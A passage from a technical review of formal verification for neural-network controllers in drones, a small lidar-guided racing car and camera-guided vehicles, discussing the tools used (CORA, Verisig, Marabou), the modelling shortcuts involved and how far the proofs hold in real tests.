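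The model has six state variables: two components of velocity, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and two coordinates of position. It comes from published equations for falling plates, with constants chosen to match the seeds. Lift depends on the angle of attack α, the angle at which the plate meets the air. At small angles the air follows the surface, and at larger ones it breaks away and the plate stalls. The model blends a formula for each case:

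lift coefficient = f C₁ sin α + (1 − f) C₂ sin 2α, with f = ½(1 − tanh((α − 14°)/6°))

The factor f is close to 1 well below 14 degrees and close to 0 well above it. The same blend is used for drag and for the point on the plate where the lift acts. Calculating the forces involves multiplying these coefficients by the airspeed, which introduces a square root, and calculating the torques involves multiplying the forces by a distance that the controller changes. Kessler and colleagues judge that the resulting model has far more nonlinear terms than any ARCH-COMP benchmark.

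The drone's task is to follow a straight line that descends at 45 degrees. Kessler and colleagues first tuned a conventional controller by hand and recorded 24 of its commands in each of nine simulated flights. They then trained networks to imitate these 216 examples. Each network has only 11 neurons in its hidden layers and issues a command every half second. They trained an ordinary network and an adversarial one. Adversarial training searches around each example for the small change in input that most alters the output, and penalises the network if its output changes sharply. Two other training methods directly penalised networks for violating the desired properties.

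Ideally, a proof would show that from any starting state the drone eventually comes close to the line and stays there forever. No available tool could handle that statement, so Kessler and colleagues split it in two. Vehicle, a specification language that uses the network verifier Marabou, checked the network without any physics. CORA checked the closed loop over a 20-second period.

Kessler and colleagues wrote five properties for Vehicle. The first two require the network to pitch the drone down whenever it is more than a certain distance above the line, and up whenever it is more than that distance below. The smaller the distance at which the proof succeeds, the better. For the first property, the proof succeeded at 46 for the ordinary network, 30 for the adversarial one, and 30 and 27 for the other two. For the second, it succeeded at 42 for all four networks. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge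 that these regions are too wide to be useful in practice.

The result for the figure of 46 may be true only because it applies to no states. The proofs cover only states within the range of the training data, where the horizontal position never exceeds 41.7. If the training flights began no higher than 4.29, the top of the starting range in the CORA test, then no state in the data's range is more than 46 above the line. The identical 42s suggest that something similar happened with the second property.

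The third property required a moderate command near the line at a moderate pitch, and it failed at every distance for both networks tested. The fourth required the network to pitch the drone up when the drone is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, and it held for every network. The fifth limited how much the output may change when the inputs move slightly away from a training example. In one of the stricter settings, it held for 17.0 per cent of the training examples with the ordinary network and 23.9 per cent with the adversarial one.

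In the CORA test, the drone started at a height between 1.43 and 4.29 and had to be within 2 of the line after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the adversarial network but not for the ordinary one. Kessler and colleagues caution that the adversarial network may have learned to imitate the original controller better, which would have little to do with robustness.

### Why the computed sets exploded

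This proof needed a simplified model, a very small starting set and, in some cases, more than eight hours of computation. The difficulty comes from the curvature of the equations. The number of variables cannot explain it, since CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds, and neither can the network, which is tiny.

At each small time step, CORA's method replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the middle of the current set, then enlarges the set enough to cover the error. The approximation needs the first derivatives of the equations, and the error bound needs the second derivatives. With six equations that each depend on six states and one command, there are 42 first derivatives and 294 second derivatives. CORA works them out as formulas, which get longer with every product or nested function in the equations. For the full glider equations, the formulas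 had more terms than MATLAB, the software CORA runs in, can handle.

Simplifying the equations made the formulas short enough, but the sets still exploded. A system with one variable is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the controller pulls deviations back towards zero at a rate λ, and the second derivative is never larger than M. For a set that extends a distance r to each side of its centre, the error of the linear approximation is at most ½Mr². The computed set then changes at the rate

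r′ = −λr + ½Mr²

If r is below 2λ/M, the set shrinks. Above that value, the added error outweighs the controller's pull, so the set grows, which makes the next error larger.

In a rigid-body quadrotor, the tilt enters through sines and cosines, whose second derivatives never exceed 1. With λ = 1, the critical width would be 2. The second derivative of the glider's blend between smooth flow and stall reaches about 35 when the angle is in radians, which would reduce the critical width to 0.06. These figures are only illustrative, since the actual calculation has six interacting variables, but they explain why Kessler and colleagues had to cut the starting set into thin slices and use time steps of a hundredth of a second. Products of curved functions also cause trouble in simpler models. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) reports significant difficulty with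 a planar quadcopter once its equations include such products.

The main change to the glider's equations was a simpler definition of the angle of attack. It ignores the fact that when the plate rotates, its middle moves through the air a little differently from its centre of mass. The effect is probably small, since it is less than a degree at a forward speed of 1 metre per second and a rotation of 1 radian per second. But the CORA problem includes no disturbance to cover the difference, so strictly, the proof does not extend to the original equations. The model also assumes an angle of attack between −90 degrees and 0, which excludes a plate that a gust has flipped over.

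The restriction on the starting set is a more serious limitation. Only the height varies, and the other five variables have exact starting values, because letting several vary at once made the sets grow uncontrollably. The proof therefore doesn't cover a real glider released one degree off level. It also assumes a starting pitch of exactly zero, which is outside the range of training data that the Vehicle results cover, so the results for the two halves of the original task can't be combined. The model also leaves out wind, although the drone is meant to travel on it.

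### Fitting the missing physics from flight data

Engineers who want a drone to fly well, and don't need a proof, can take a different approach. They keep a simple set of equations and use flight data to learn what it gets wrong. The correction is called a residual model:

real acceleration = acceleration from the equations + residual(state, command)

The best-known example is Swift, the racing drone of Kaufmann and colleagues, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its simulator already included motor lag, battery voltage and an aerodynamic model fitted to flight data, in which the vertical force alone has seven terms. A network trained in this simulator flew the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. Kaufmann and colleagues used the recordings to fit two residual models. One corrected the simulated accelerations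 by finding the five recorded moments, out of 800 to 1,000, that were most similar in state and thrust, and averaging their residuals. The other imitated errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifts when motion blur spoils the camera images. The network then trained further in the corrected simulator.

To test whether such corrections matter, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three controllers designed for idealised conditions. One had trained with randomly varied physics to make it more robust. With simple dynamics and perfect knowledge of the drone's state, all the controllers finished the course, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, none of the three completed a lap, while Swift slowed only a little.

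Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. The others improved when given the same model of sensor errors, but only Swift reliably finished. They report no similar test for the aerodynamics. The experiment is good evidence that a controller designed for simple physics can fail badly in realistic physics, but it does not show how much the 50 seconds of acceleration data contributed.

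Swift's residuals are also specific to one track and one kind of drone. The races took place in a hangar, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. In a commentary summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the roboticist Guido de Croon says the system would have to cope with wind, changing light and other disturbances to win in any environment.

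A residual model based on the five nearest recordings is awkward to use in a proof, because a small change in the drone's state can replace one recording with another and make the predicted acceleration jump. Methods that rely on derivatives cannot handle such jumps. *Neural Lander* (2018) instead modelled the ground effect with a neural network and limited how steeply its output could vary, which made it possible to prove that the landing controller is stable. The network also predicted the forces better than theoretical formulas did. The paper claims that its analysis also implies generalisation to unseen conditions, but it leaves wind from a bank of fans to future work.

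*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021) added a learned ground-effect network of this kind to the drone's equations and trained a safety certificate for the combined model. In simulation, its controller brought the drone close to the target height, while a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model did not reach it. Simulated flights are weaker evidence than checking the certificate at every state.

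### Proofs with wind or a learned term

A typical guarantee for a controller with a residual model starts from a Lyapunov function V, a measure of how far the drone is from where it should be. If V decreases along every run, the drone converges on its target. The residual model is never exact, so its remaining error acts as a disturbance. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) derives the inequality

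V′ ≤ −c₁e² + c₂eρ

where e is the size of the tracking error, ρ is a bound on the error of the learned model, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. V must decrease whenever e is larger than c₂ρ/c₁. Closer in, the disturbance may win, so the drone is only guaranteed to end up near its target, at a distance proportional to ρ. The bound ρ itself holds only with a stated probability, so the guarantee for the flight does too.

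Wei and colleagues prove a result of the same form for the planar quadrotor, but their guarantee is not probabilistic. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then check that the function decreases across a region by dividing that region into ever smaller pieces. The proof excludes a ball of radius 0.12 around the hovering state, where the wind may have more effect than the controller. The region extends only 0.4 metres to each side and 0.3 metres up and down.

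The wind in this proof can change the drone's horizontal acceleration by at most 0.003 metres per second squared. On a 2-kilogram drone, that is a force of 0.006 newtons, about the weight of a small paper clip. A simulated quadcopter in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) has a sideways drag coefficient of 0.3. If that means 0.3 newtons for each metre per second of airspeed, the proof covers a draught of at most 2 centimetres per second for a drone with the same drag. A light breeze of 3 metres per second would push 150 times as hard. If 0.12 is close to the smallest radius that works, the inequality above suggests that the same controller could tolerate only about 2.5 times more wind before the excluded ball reached the edge of the region. A stronger controller or a larger region might allow more, but would require another verification.

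Other recent work includes realistic wind but gives weaker guarantees. In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026), an adversary chooses winds of up to 3 metres per second against a planar quadrotor with linear and quadratic drag. For 2 seconds, the quadrotor has to avoid hitting the ground or tipping too far. The method trains a neural network to approximate the solution of this contest. The approximation can be wrong in places, so it is not a proof of safety without a further check. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) assumes that the controller knows the disturbing force, and supports its claim of stability with tests from a million random starting states, all of which reached the target.

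The controller for the simulated quadcopter with the 0.3 drag coefficient is not given the drag formula and learns the missing forces in flight. Its bound on the remaining error held 98.77 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent. A comparison method's bound held half the time.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) tests learning in flight on a real 38-gram quadrotor, in fan-generated wind of 7.62 metres per second. Its residual network can keep retraining on roughly the last 60 seconds of data, which lets the model follow a changing wind. But retraining also changes the network that a proof would have to cover, so a check that takes minutes would always apply to an earlier version.

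### The price of a better model

In Wei and colleagues' tests, verification time rose steeply with the number of state variables. On a graphics processor, checking that the Lyapunov function decreases took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum with two variables, 11 seconds for a cart-pole with four, 8.4 minutes for the planar quadrotor with six and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. These systems differ in other ways too, but Wei and colleagues also name the growth in verification time with the number of variables as the main obstacle to larger problems.

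Several of the missing effects add variables. Modelling motor lag requires tracking each propeller's speed, which would bring the planar quadrotor from six variables to eight, and the battery voltage would be a ninth. Swift's simulator uses 17 numbers for the drone and its motors, not counting the battery. Some methods scale better to more variables. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller for a ten-variable quadrotor in under ten minutes and verify a region in which all runs converge towards one another. Their check examines 2ⁿ corner cases for n variables, or 1,024 for this drone. Adding four motor speeds would raise that to 16,384, which a graphics processor can probably still handle.

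Drag and ground effect add no variables if they depend only on the drone's current motion and position, but they do add curvature, which caused CORA to fail on the glider. An engineer can avoid adding variables or curvature by keeping the rigid-body equations and treating the remaining effects as a disturbance, but the controller may not be strong enough to overcome real drag and wind at every state in the region. A residual model makes the disturbance smaller, but it has to be included in the equations, which adds its curvature to them.

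The best option depends on the flight. For a drone that hovers indoors, well away from the floor, drag and ground effect are small, and adding a modest disturbance to the rigid-body equations may cover them. This doesn't work for the seed-shaped glider, because it relies on aerodynamic forces to stay in the air.

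## A small racing car: proved safe in the model, tested in a hallway

A slow car on a flat floor is much easier to model than a drone, because its wheels largely determine where it goes. In an early experiment, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (*Case Study*, 2020) verified neural controllers for such a car and then ran them on real hardware. They used an F1/10 (also known as F1TENTH), a one-tenth-scale racing car that several research groups use as a test platform. The car had to drive along a hallway 1.5 metres wide and take a right-angled turn without hitting a wall. The network received only a lidar scan and returned only a steering angle.

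### The car and its lidar as equations

The car follows a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point:

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, v′ = 1.633 (0.2(u − 4) − v), θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45

Here x and y are the position, v the speed, θ the heading, u the throttle and δ the steering angle. The 0.45 is the distance between the axles in metres, and the other constants come from measurements of the real car. Ivanov and colleagues fixed the throttle at 16, so the speed settles at 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres per second. The network sets the steering angle ten times a second, up to 15 degrees either way. At 15 degrees the car's turning radius is 1.7 metres, so it has to start its turn early.

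The usual version of this model includes a slip angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass moves. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the arctangent in its formula. They saw no significant loss of accuracy. Even at full lock, where the formula gives 7.6 degrees, the change mostly affects which point on the car x and y refer to, because the simplified equations are exact for the midpoint of the rear axle.

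Neither version allows the tyres to slide sideways. Ivanov and colleagues expect the model to work reasonably well below 5 metres per second. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) also found a real F1/10 comparable to the bicycle model at lower speeds, but the speed at which sliding becomes significant was unknown. Delay, which the equations above leave out, may matter more. *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024) estimates a delay of 80 milliseconds between measurement and steering on its own car. At 2.4 metres per second, a car travels 19 centimetres in that time.

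The lidar model uses simple geometry. If a wall is at a perpendicular distance d, a ray at an angle φ from the perpendicular has length d / cos φ, and any reading beyond 5 metres counts as 5. The length is very sensitive to φ when the ray runs almost parallel to the wall. For a car 0.75 metres from the wall, changing φ from 80 to 81 degrees lengthens the ray by 48 centimetres, so a small uncertainty in heading becomes a large uncertainty in the reading.

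Near a corner, the model also has to determine which wall each ray hits, by comparing the ray's angle with the direction of the corner. This is easy for a single car position, but a reachability tool works with a set of positions, and the same ray may hit different walls from different positions in the set. The tool then has to compute each case separately, and every case can split again at the next reading. At worst, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rays.

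### What Ivanov and colleagues proved

They trained 12 controllers that use 21 rays and four that use 41 or 61. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The controllers learned by trial and error in the model, with a reward for every step without a crash and a large penalty for crashing. A smaller penalty discouraged sharp steering outside the turns, since smooth controllers are easier to verify. Half of the 21-ray controllers were trained with the learning algorithm DDPG and half with TD3, its more stable successor.

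The car starts somewhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. It must never come within 0.3 metres of a wall for seven seconds, which is long enough to reach top speed, take the turn and drive roughly to the middle of the next hallway. Neither the equations of motion nor the lidar formula includes a disturbance, so the proof assumes that the sensor is perfect and the car moves exactly as modelled.

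Verisig, the verification tool, converts the network into differential equations so that a standard reachability tool can process the network and the car together. Ivanov and colleagues could not express the lidar model in any of the other tools. They cut the 20-centimetre strip into 40 slices and ran Verisig on each separately, using narrower slices where the computed sets grew too large. It verified ten of the 12 controllers. It had not finished the other two after ten hours, even with slices a millimetre wide, but this does not show that those controllers are unsafe.

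Each slice took between one and six and a half hours on average. The verified controller that took longest needed 100 slices of 0.2 centimetres, or about 466 hours of computation for seven seconds of driving. Ivanov and colleagues put the network's share of the time at roughly 10 per cent, though their figures range from 5 to 12 per cent for the smaller networks and from 17 to 20 per cent for the larger ones. Analysing the car and its lidar took the rest, so a faster method for analysing networks would save only a little time.

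A full scan has 1,081 rays, and the paper gives Verisig's limit as around 40. That figure is slightly generous because it rests on a single 41-ray network, for which Verisig finished 98 of 100 slices. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two after 24 hours. Verisig failed on the larger 41-ray network and on both 61-ray networks.

### Twelve controllers in two versions of a hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one. With the car standing still, more than 90 per cent of the lidar rays that returned normally gave distances within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. The problem was the rays that did not return. A shiny surface can reflect the laser beam away from the sensor, which then reports open space where there is a wall.

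Ivanov and colleagues therefore tested each 21-ray controller in ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten more with the hallway left as it was. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, an easier standard than the 0.3 metres in the proof. The table combines their verification and driving results.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Slice width that Verisig needed | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
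|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 0.2 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | Not verified | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | Not verified | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
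| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, compared with only 72 in the unmodified hallway. The car, the networks and the walls were the same in both tests, so the difference is strong evidence that reflections caused most of the extra crashes. Ivanov and colleagues also blame lidar faults for the 11 crashes in the covered hallway, where they could not eliminate every reflection.

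These crashes do not contradict the proofs, because the lidar formula assumes that no ray misses a wall. Adding a disturbance to the formula would not easily fix this. If any ray could read 5 metres at any moment, all of them could do so at once, and no controller could find the turn from a scan that shows no walls. A useful model would have to limit how many rays can fail, where and for how long, and those limits depend on the building.

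### Did verification predict safe driving?

In the covered hallway, the ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance, but the verified controllers did no better than the unverified ones. The data support a weaker claim, that controllers trained in this model usually drive safely in a hallway that resembles it.

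The samples are too small to settle the question either way. If the runs were independent, 19 safe runs out of 20 would be consistent with a true success rate of 75 to almost 100 per cent, and 90 out of 100 with a rate of 82 to 95 per cent. Even these ranges overstate the evidence, because all 20 unverified runs came from only two networks.

Ten runs also give little information about any single controller in the covered hallway. A controller that crashes in a tenth of its runs has a 35 per cent chance of completing all ten without a crash. The worst score there, 7 out of 10, could be due to chance, because if all 12 controllers had a true success rate of 90 per cent, at least one would more likely than not score 7 or lower. Ten runs are still enough to detect a large difference, such as the one between 9 safe runs and none in the unmodified hallway. One of the controllers with no safe runs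 there was verified.

How hard a controller was to verify may be more informative about how safely it drives than whether the proof succeeded. When Verisig needs narrower slices, small differences in the starting position probably have large effects on the car's path. Simulated paths for two DDPG controllers that needed 0.2-centimetre slices varied drastically with the starting position. One of these controllers was safe in none of its ten unmodified runs, and the other was safe in four. Across all the controllers, those verified with 0.5-centimetre slices were safe in 52 of 70 unmodified runs, compared with 20 of 50 for the rest.

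But the training algorithm could explain this pattern equally well. All six TD3 controllers passed with 0.5-centimetre slices, and they were safe in 50 of 60 unmodified runs. The pattern disappears when only the DDPG controllers are compared. The only one that passed with the wider slices was safe in two of ten runs, while the other five averaged four safe runs out of ten.

Ivanov and colleagues also reproduced the failures in simulation. They removed five of the 21 rays at random near the turn to imitate a scan that had led to a crash. The two sensitive DDPG controllers were then safe in 24 and 51 per cent of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75 and 83 per cent. Out of ten runs each in the real hallway, the same DDPG controllers were safe in 0 and 4, and the TD3 controllers in 9 each. So a simple fault model, chosen after the crashes, was able to distinguish the fragile controllers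 from the sturdier ones. The researchers could not train a controller that withstood such faults, even when they added noise and varied the starting conditions during training. They suggest networks with some memory, which could use earlier scans to predict the position of a wall missing from the current one.

### Proofs for whole tracks

In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) extended the approach from a seven-second proof covering one corner to tracks of any length, built from straight sections and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. For each kind of segment, they defined an entry region and an exit region. They then proved that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without touching a wall, and that every exit region fits inside the entry region of whatever segment comes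 next. Together, these proofs show that any sequence of these segments is safe.

Separate networks handle the 90-degree and 120-degree turns, and others use the lidar scan to identify which segment the car is in. These recognition networks make mistakes because, with the lidar's 5-metre range, a sharp turn can look just like a straight hallway from a distance. The proof covers the combined controller, including moments when the wrong steering network is active.

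The entry regions are tiny. The one their algorithm found is 8 centimetres wide, requires a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second, and allows the heading to deviate by only about a quarter of a degree. They enlarged it slightly for the proof and cut it into 1,000 pieces for each kind of turn. Verifying a piece took 6 to 12 hours on average, so the four kinds of turn needed about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on an 80-core machine with every core busy.

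Much of this verification work comes from the controller's sampling rate. The controller reads the lidar every tenth of a second, so the car may be up to 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller can react, and the proof has to cover every position in that range. Without that uncertainty, 20 pieces per turn were enough.

This proof is about the model, which assumes the same perfect lidar as before. The guarantee for an endless track requires the car to leave every turn pointing almost exactly straight ahead. If a real car's lidar fails to detect a wall in one turn, the car could easily end up outside the entry region, and the proof would then not apply to the rest of its drive.

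### Putting lidar errors into the model

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, also divide the track into segments, but compute the probability of a failure instead of ruling it out. Their simulated car moves on a grid and faces one of eight directions. A network estimates the car's position from 21 lidar rays, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to steer. The researchers test the network on simulated scans from every grid position and count how often it gives each wrong answer. They use these frequencies to model the car and its network as a chain of random steps, then use a standard tool to calculate the chance of hitting a wall or taking too long.

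If the car starts well placed at least 90 per cent of the time, the probability of failure is at most 6.9 per cent for four right turns in a row and 33.8 per cent for four left turns. Because the grid is coarse, these figures are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a description of a real car. They still show that a system that works on one track can be unacceptable on its mirror image.

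The same method could include reflections if the scans came from a real hallway. However, the chain draws a new, independent error at every step, which would be a poor assumption near a glass door. The door produces the same error for as long as the car faces it, and a run of identical errors is more dangerous than an occasional one.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out that geometric lidar models miss reflected rays. They measure how far a network's position estimates are from the truth in recorded runs, so they don't need a sensor model. From these errors they calculate a bound that should hold for 95 per cent of new runs under the same conditions, and pass it to Verisig as a disturbance. The bound varies with the car's position and heading, since rays may reflect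 only when the car faces a surface at a certain angle. If the recorded runs include reflections, the errors they cause count towards the bound.

They applied this to an F1/10-type car taking a turn and got smaller reachable sets than with bounds that vary only with time. The car uses a conventional steering controller, so the result does not cover a network that steers directly from the scan, like the one in the 2020 experiment.

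Other recent work tests controllers or monitors under lidar faults but proves nothing about the controllers or monitors. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests a runtime monitor by simulating the 2020 car with three or five lidar rays missing, or with up to a metre of noise. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) simulates an F1TENTH car with impaired lidar that has to overtake a slower car.

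### A backup controller that takes over

An alternative is to leave the network unverified and check its commands while the car is driving. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues do this on an F1/10 car in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. They use the simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller with a backup. Twenty times a second, a program computes everywhere the car could be during the next second if it held its current steering command. If that set touches a wall or an obstacle on a stored map, the backup takes over. The network regains control once its commands have passed the check for 1.25 seconds.

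The check has to finish within 25 milliseconds, so it starts with a rough over-approximation and refines it for as long as time allows. It uses only the network's current command, so the network's size doesn't matter. One of the four controllers that Musau and colleagues tested was a camera network with 1.6 million parameters, far larger than any network Verisig could handle in the hallway study.

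In 1,440 simulated runs among traffic cones, the car collided 93 times. More than half of these collisions happened at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second, with controllers trained to imitate a driver. In later experiments, looking more than one second ahead eliminated these collisions. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs without obstacles.

The real-world result provides little evidence about the networks because they were in control only 9 to 26 per cent of the time. One lidar network that had driven 99 per cent of the time in simulation at half a metre per second drove less than 25 per cent of the time on the real track at the same speed. Musau and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to differences between simulation and reality, but mainly to the track, most of which was less than a metre wide. In a space that narrow, almost any steering command leads into a wall if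 the car holds it for a full second. A more accurate check would predict how the network will change its command during that second, but this requires a model of its future sensor readings. The difficulty of modelling those readings also limits offline proofs.

The hardware runs therefore mostly tested the backup, which nobody had verified. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the reachability algorithm but not the complete system, because the car can reach a state from which the backup can no longer avoid a crash. Reflections could cause trouble here too. The check gets wall positions from the map, so a missing lidar ray does not remove a wall. But the backup steers towards gaps, and a reflective wall can look like a gap in a lidar scan.

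## Vehicles guided by cameras: verifying against a learned image generator

No formula models a camera the way one modeled the lidar in the hallway study, and even that formula's assumptions failed for reflective walls. Since 2021, one line of research has replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images, called a perception surrogate, and has proved controllers safe against those images. This makes the problem small enough for existing tools to attempt, but the proof depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

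### Why no equation gives the image

Part of the relationship between position and image is simple geometry. A point X metres to the side of a camera and Z metres ahead of it appears at a distance fX/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. This geometry can be enough for a scene of a few painted lines in known places. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) note that geometric methods work well for runway landing and lane keeping but struggle in less structured surroundings.

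Geometry gives the position of a point in the image but not its brightness, which depends on the paint, the sun, the camera's exposure and any tyre marks on the ground. None of these is part of the vehicle's state. The usual model of a taxiing aircraft also records only its heading and its distance from the centreline, not how far along the taxiway it is. Since the centreline is dashed, cameras on two aircraft in the same modelled state can record different images, one with a dash directly ahead and one without.

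A proof therefore needs a description of all the images that could occur in each state. Limiting each pixel separately would allow far too many images. An image of 8 by 16 pixels, each either black or white, has about 3 × 10³⁸ versions, nearly all of which look like static. Researchers often take a real image and allow a small change to every pixel, but this misses skid marks or changes in lighting, which alter many pixels together.

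### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried a learned generator on a taxiing aircraft. A Cessna 208B rolls down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ from each image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

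φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

With p in metres and the angles in degrees, an aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead steers back at 3.7 degrees.

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other, in which one generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from the training images. Both also receive the aircraft's state, so the generator learns what the runway looks like in each state. It also takes two inputs called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. Katz and colleagues intended them to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, including how much of a centreline dash is visible.

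They then fed the generator's output into the perception network. The combined network has four inputs (the two state variables and the two latents) and returns an estimate of the state. The images are only intermediate values inside this network, so a verifier can treat it like any other small controller.

Several simplifications made this practical. The training images came from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator and covered one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues reduced them to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. They trained a simpler network to imitate the original generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original's architecture. They also cut the range of each latent from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the ends of the original range often produced flawed images.

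The proof divides the states into 16,384 rectangular cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering command over all allowed latents, and these bounds determine which cells the aircraft could reach next. The result guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft comes close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. Both guarantees apply only to images the generator can produce.

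### Cells that are too coarse for small steps

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found two sources of unnecessary over-approximation in this method. The method bounds the command separately from the state, which loses the connection between them, as in the earlier example where x + u is always zero. It also rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. They reduced the first error by analysing the generator, controller and plant together, and the second by joining two or three steps into one large network before rounding. The set of cells in which the taxiing aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 to 240.

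They also applied the method to emergency braking, where a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a second turns that estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

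When they analysed one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, not even the one with the slowest cars at the greatest distance. A car in that cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. But if it starts at the near edge, it crosses into the next cell, and the method then has to consider every position in that cell. The computed set can therefore advance 60 centimetres per step, or 12 metres per second. The car's speed also falls by less than a cell's width per step, so rounding to whole cells restores it, and the modelled car never stops.

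Joining three steps let them verify 2,669 cells. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463, leaving 3,868 cells, or 38.7 per cent, unresolved. Running the controller less often reduced this number because the car moved further between roundings. At 5 commands a second, the car crashed from slightly more cells, but only 3.5 per cent of all cells remained unresolved.

The generator in this test had four latents, each limited to ±0.01. According to the paper, the latents are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so all four would fall within those limits about four times in a billion. If the generator was trained that way, the proof covers almost no visual variation and comes close to assuming a single image for each distance.

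### One image per state

Geng and colleagues removed the latents. They argue that latents have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to give them wide bounds and its analysis includes images that the camera would never produce. Their deterministic world model is a network that generates exactly one image for each state.

The researchers trained the image generator to reproduce the parts of the image that matter to the controller. They found these parts by covering small patches of each image and recording how much the controller's command changed. A second training term penalised any difference between the controller's responses to the generated and original images.

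On four simulated tasks, including a braking car, the error in the controller's commands was 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than with a GAN. The computed bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Unlike in the other braking studies, the strength of the brakes also varied, from 8 to 10 in the paper's units, so the proof had to cover that range as well as small ranges of distance and speed. The best of the eight methods compared still left 55.6 per cent of the starting set unresolved at the 800-second time limit.

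A generator that produces only one image per distance cannot represent changes in lighting. Suppose the controller brakes correctly at noon but fails to detect the car ahead at dusk. The generator is likely to learn an image somewhere between the noon and dusk views, and a proof about that image may hold for neither time of day.

### A renderer with the sun as an input

In September 2026, the team behind CLIPPER proposed a compromise. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the latents but gave each one a physical meaning. Their renderer is a function

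g(s, z)

that turns a state s and a list of latents z into an image. In the colour braking model, z is a single number, the height of the sun from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. Bounds on z are therefore a statement about the world that anyone can check, unlike bounds of ±0.01 on an arbitrary number.

The state passes through a layer that turns it into a coarse 4 by 4 grid of features, and three further stages each double the resolution. The latent comes in near the end and changes the features h by

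γ(z)h + β(z)

where γ and β are simple linear functions of z. This rescales and shifts each channel as a whole, so the sun's height can change colours and brightness but has little influence on where the car ahead appears. All the operations are ones that standard verifiers can bound. The colour model has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the GAN it replaces, and training takes about 30 seconds.

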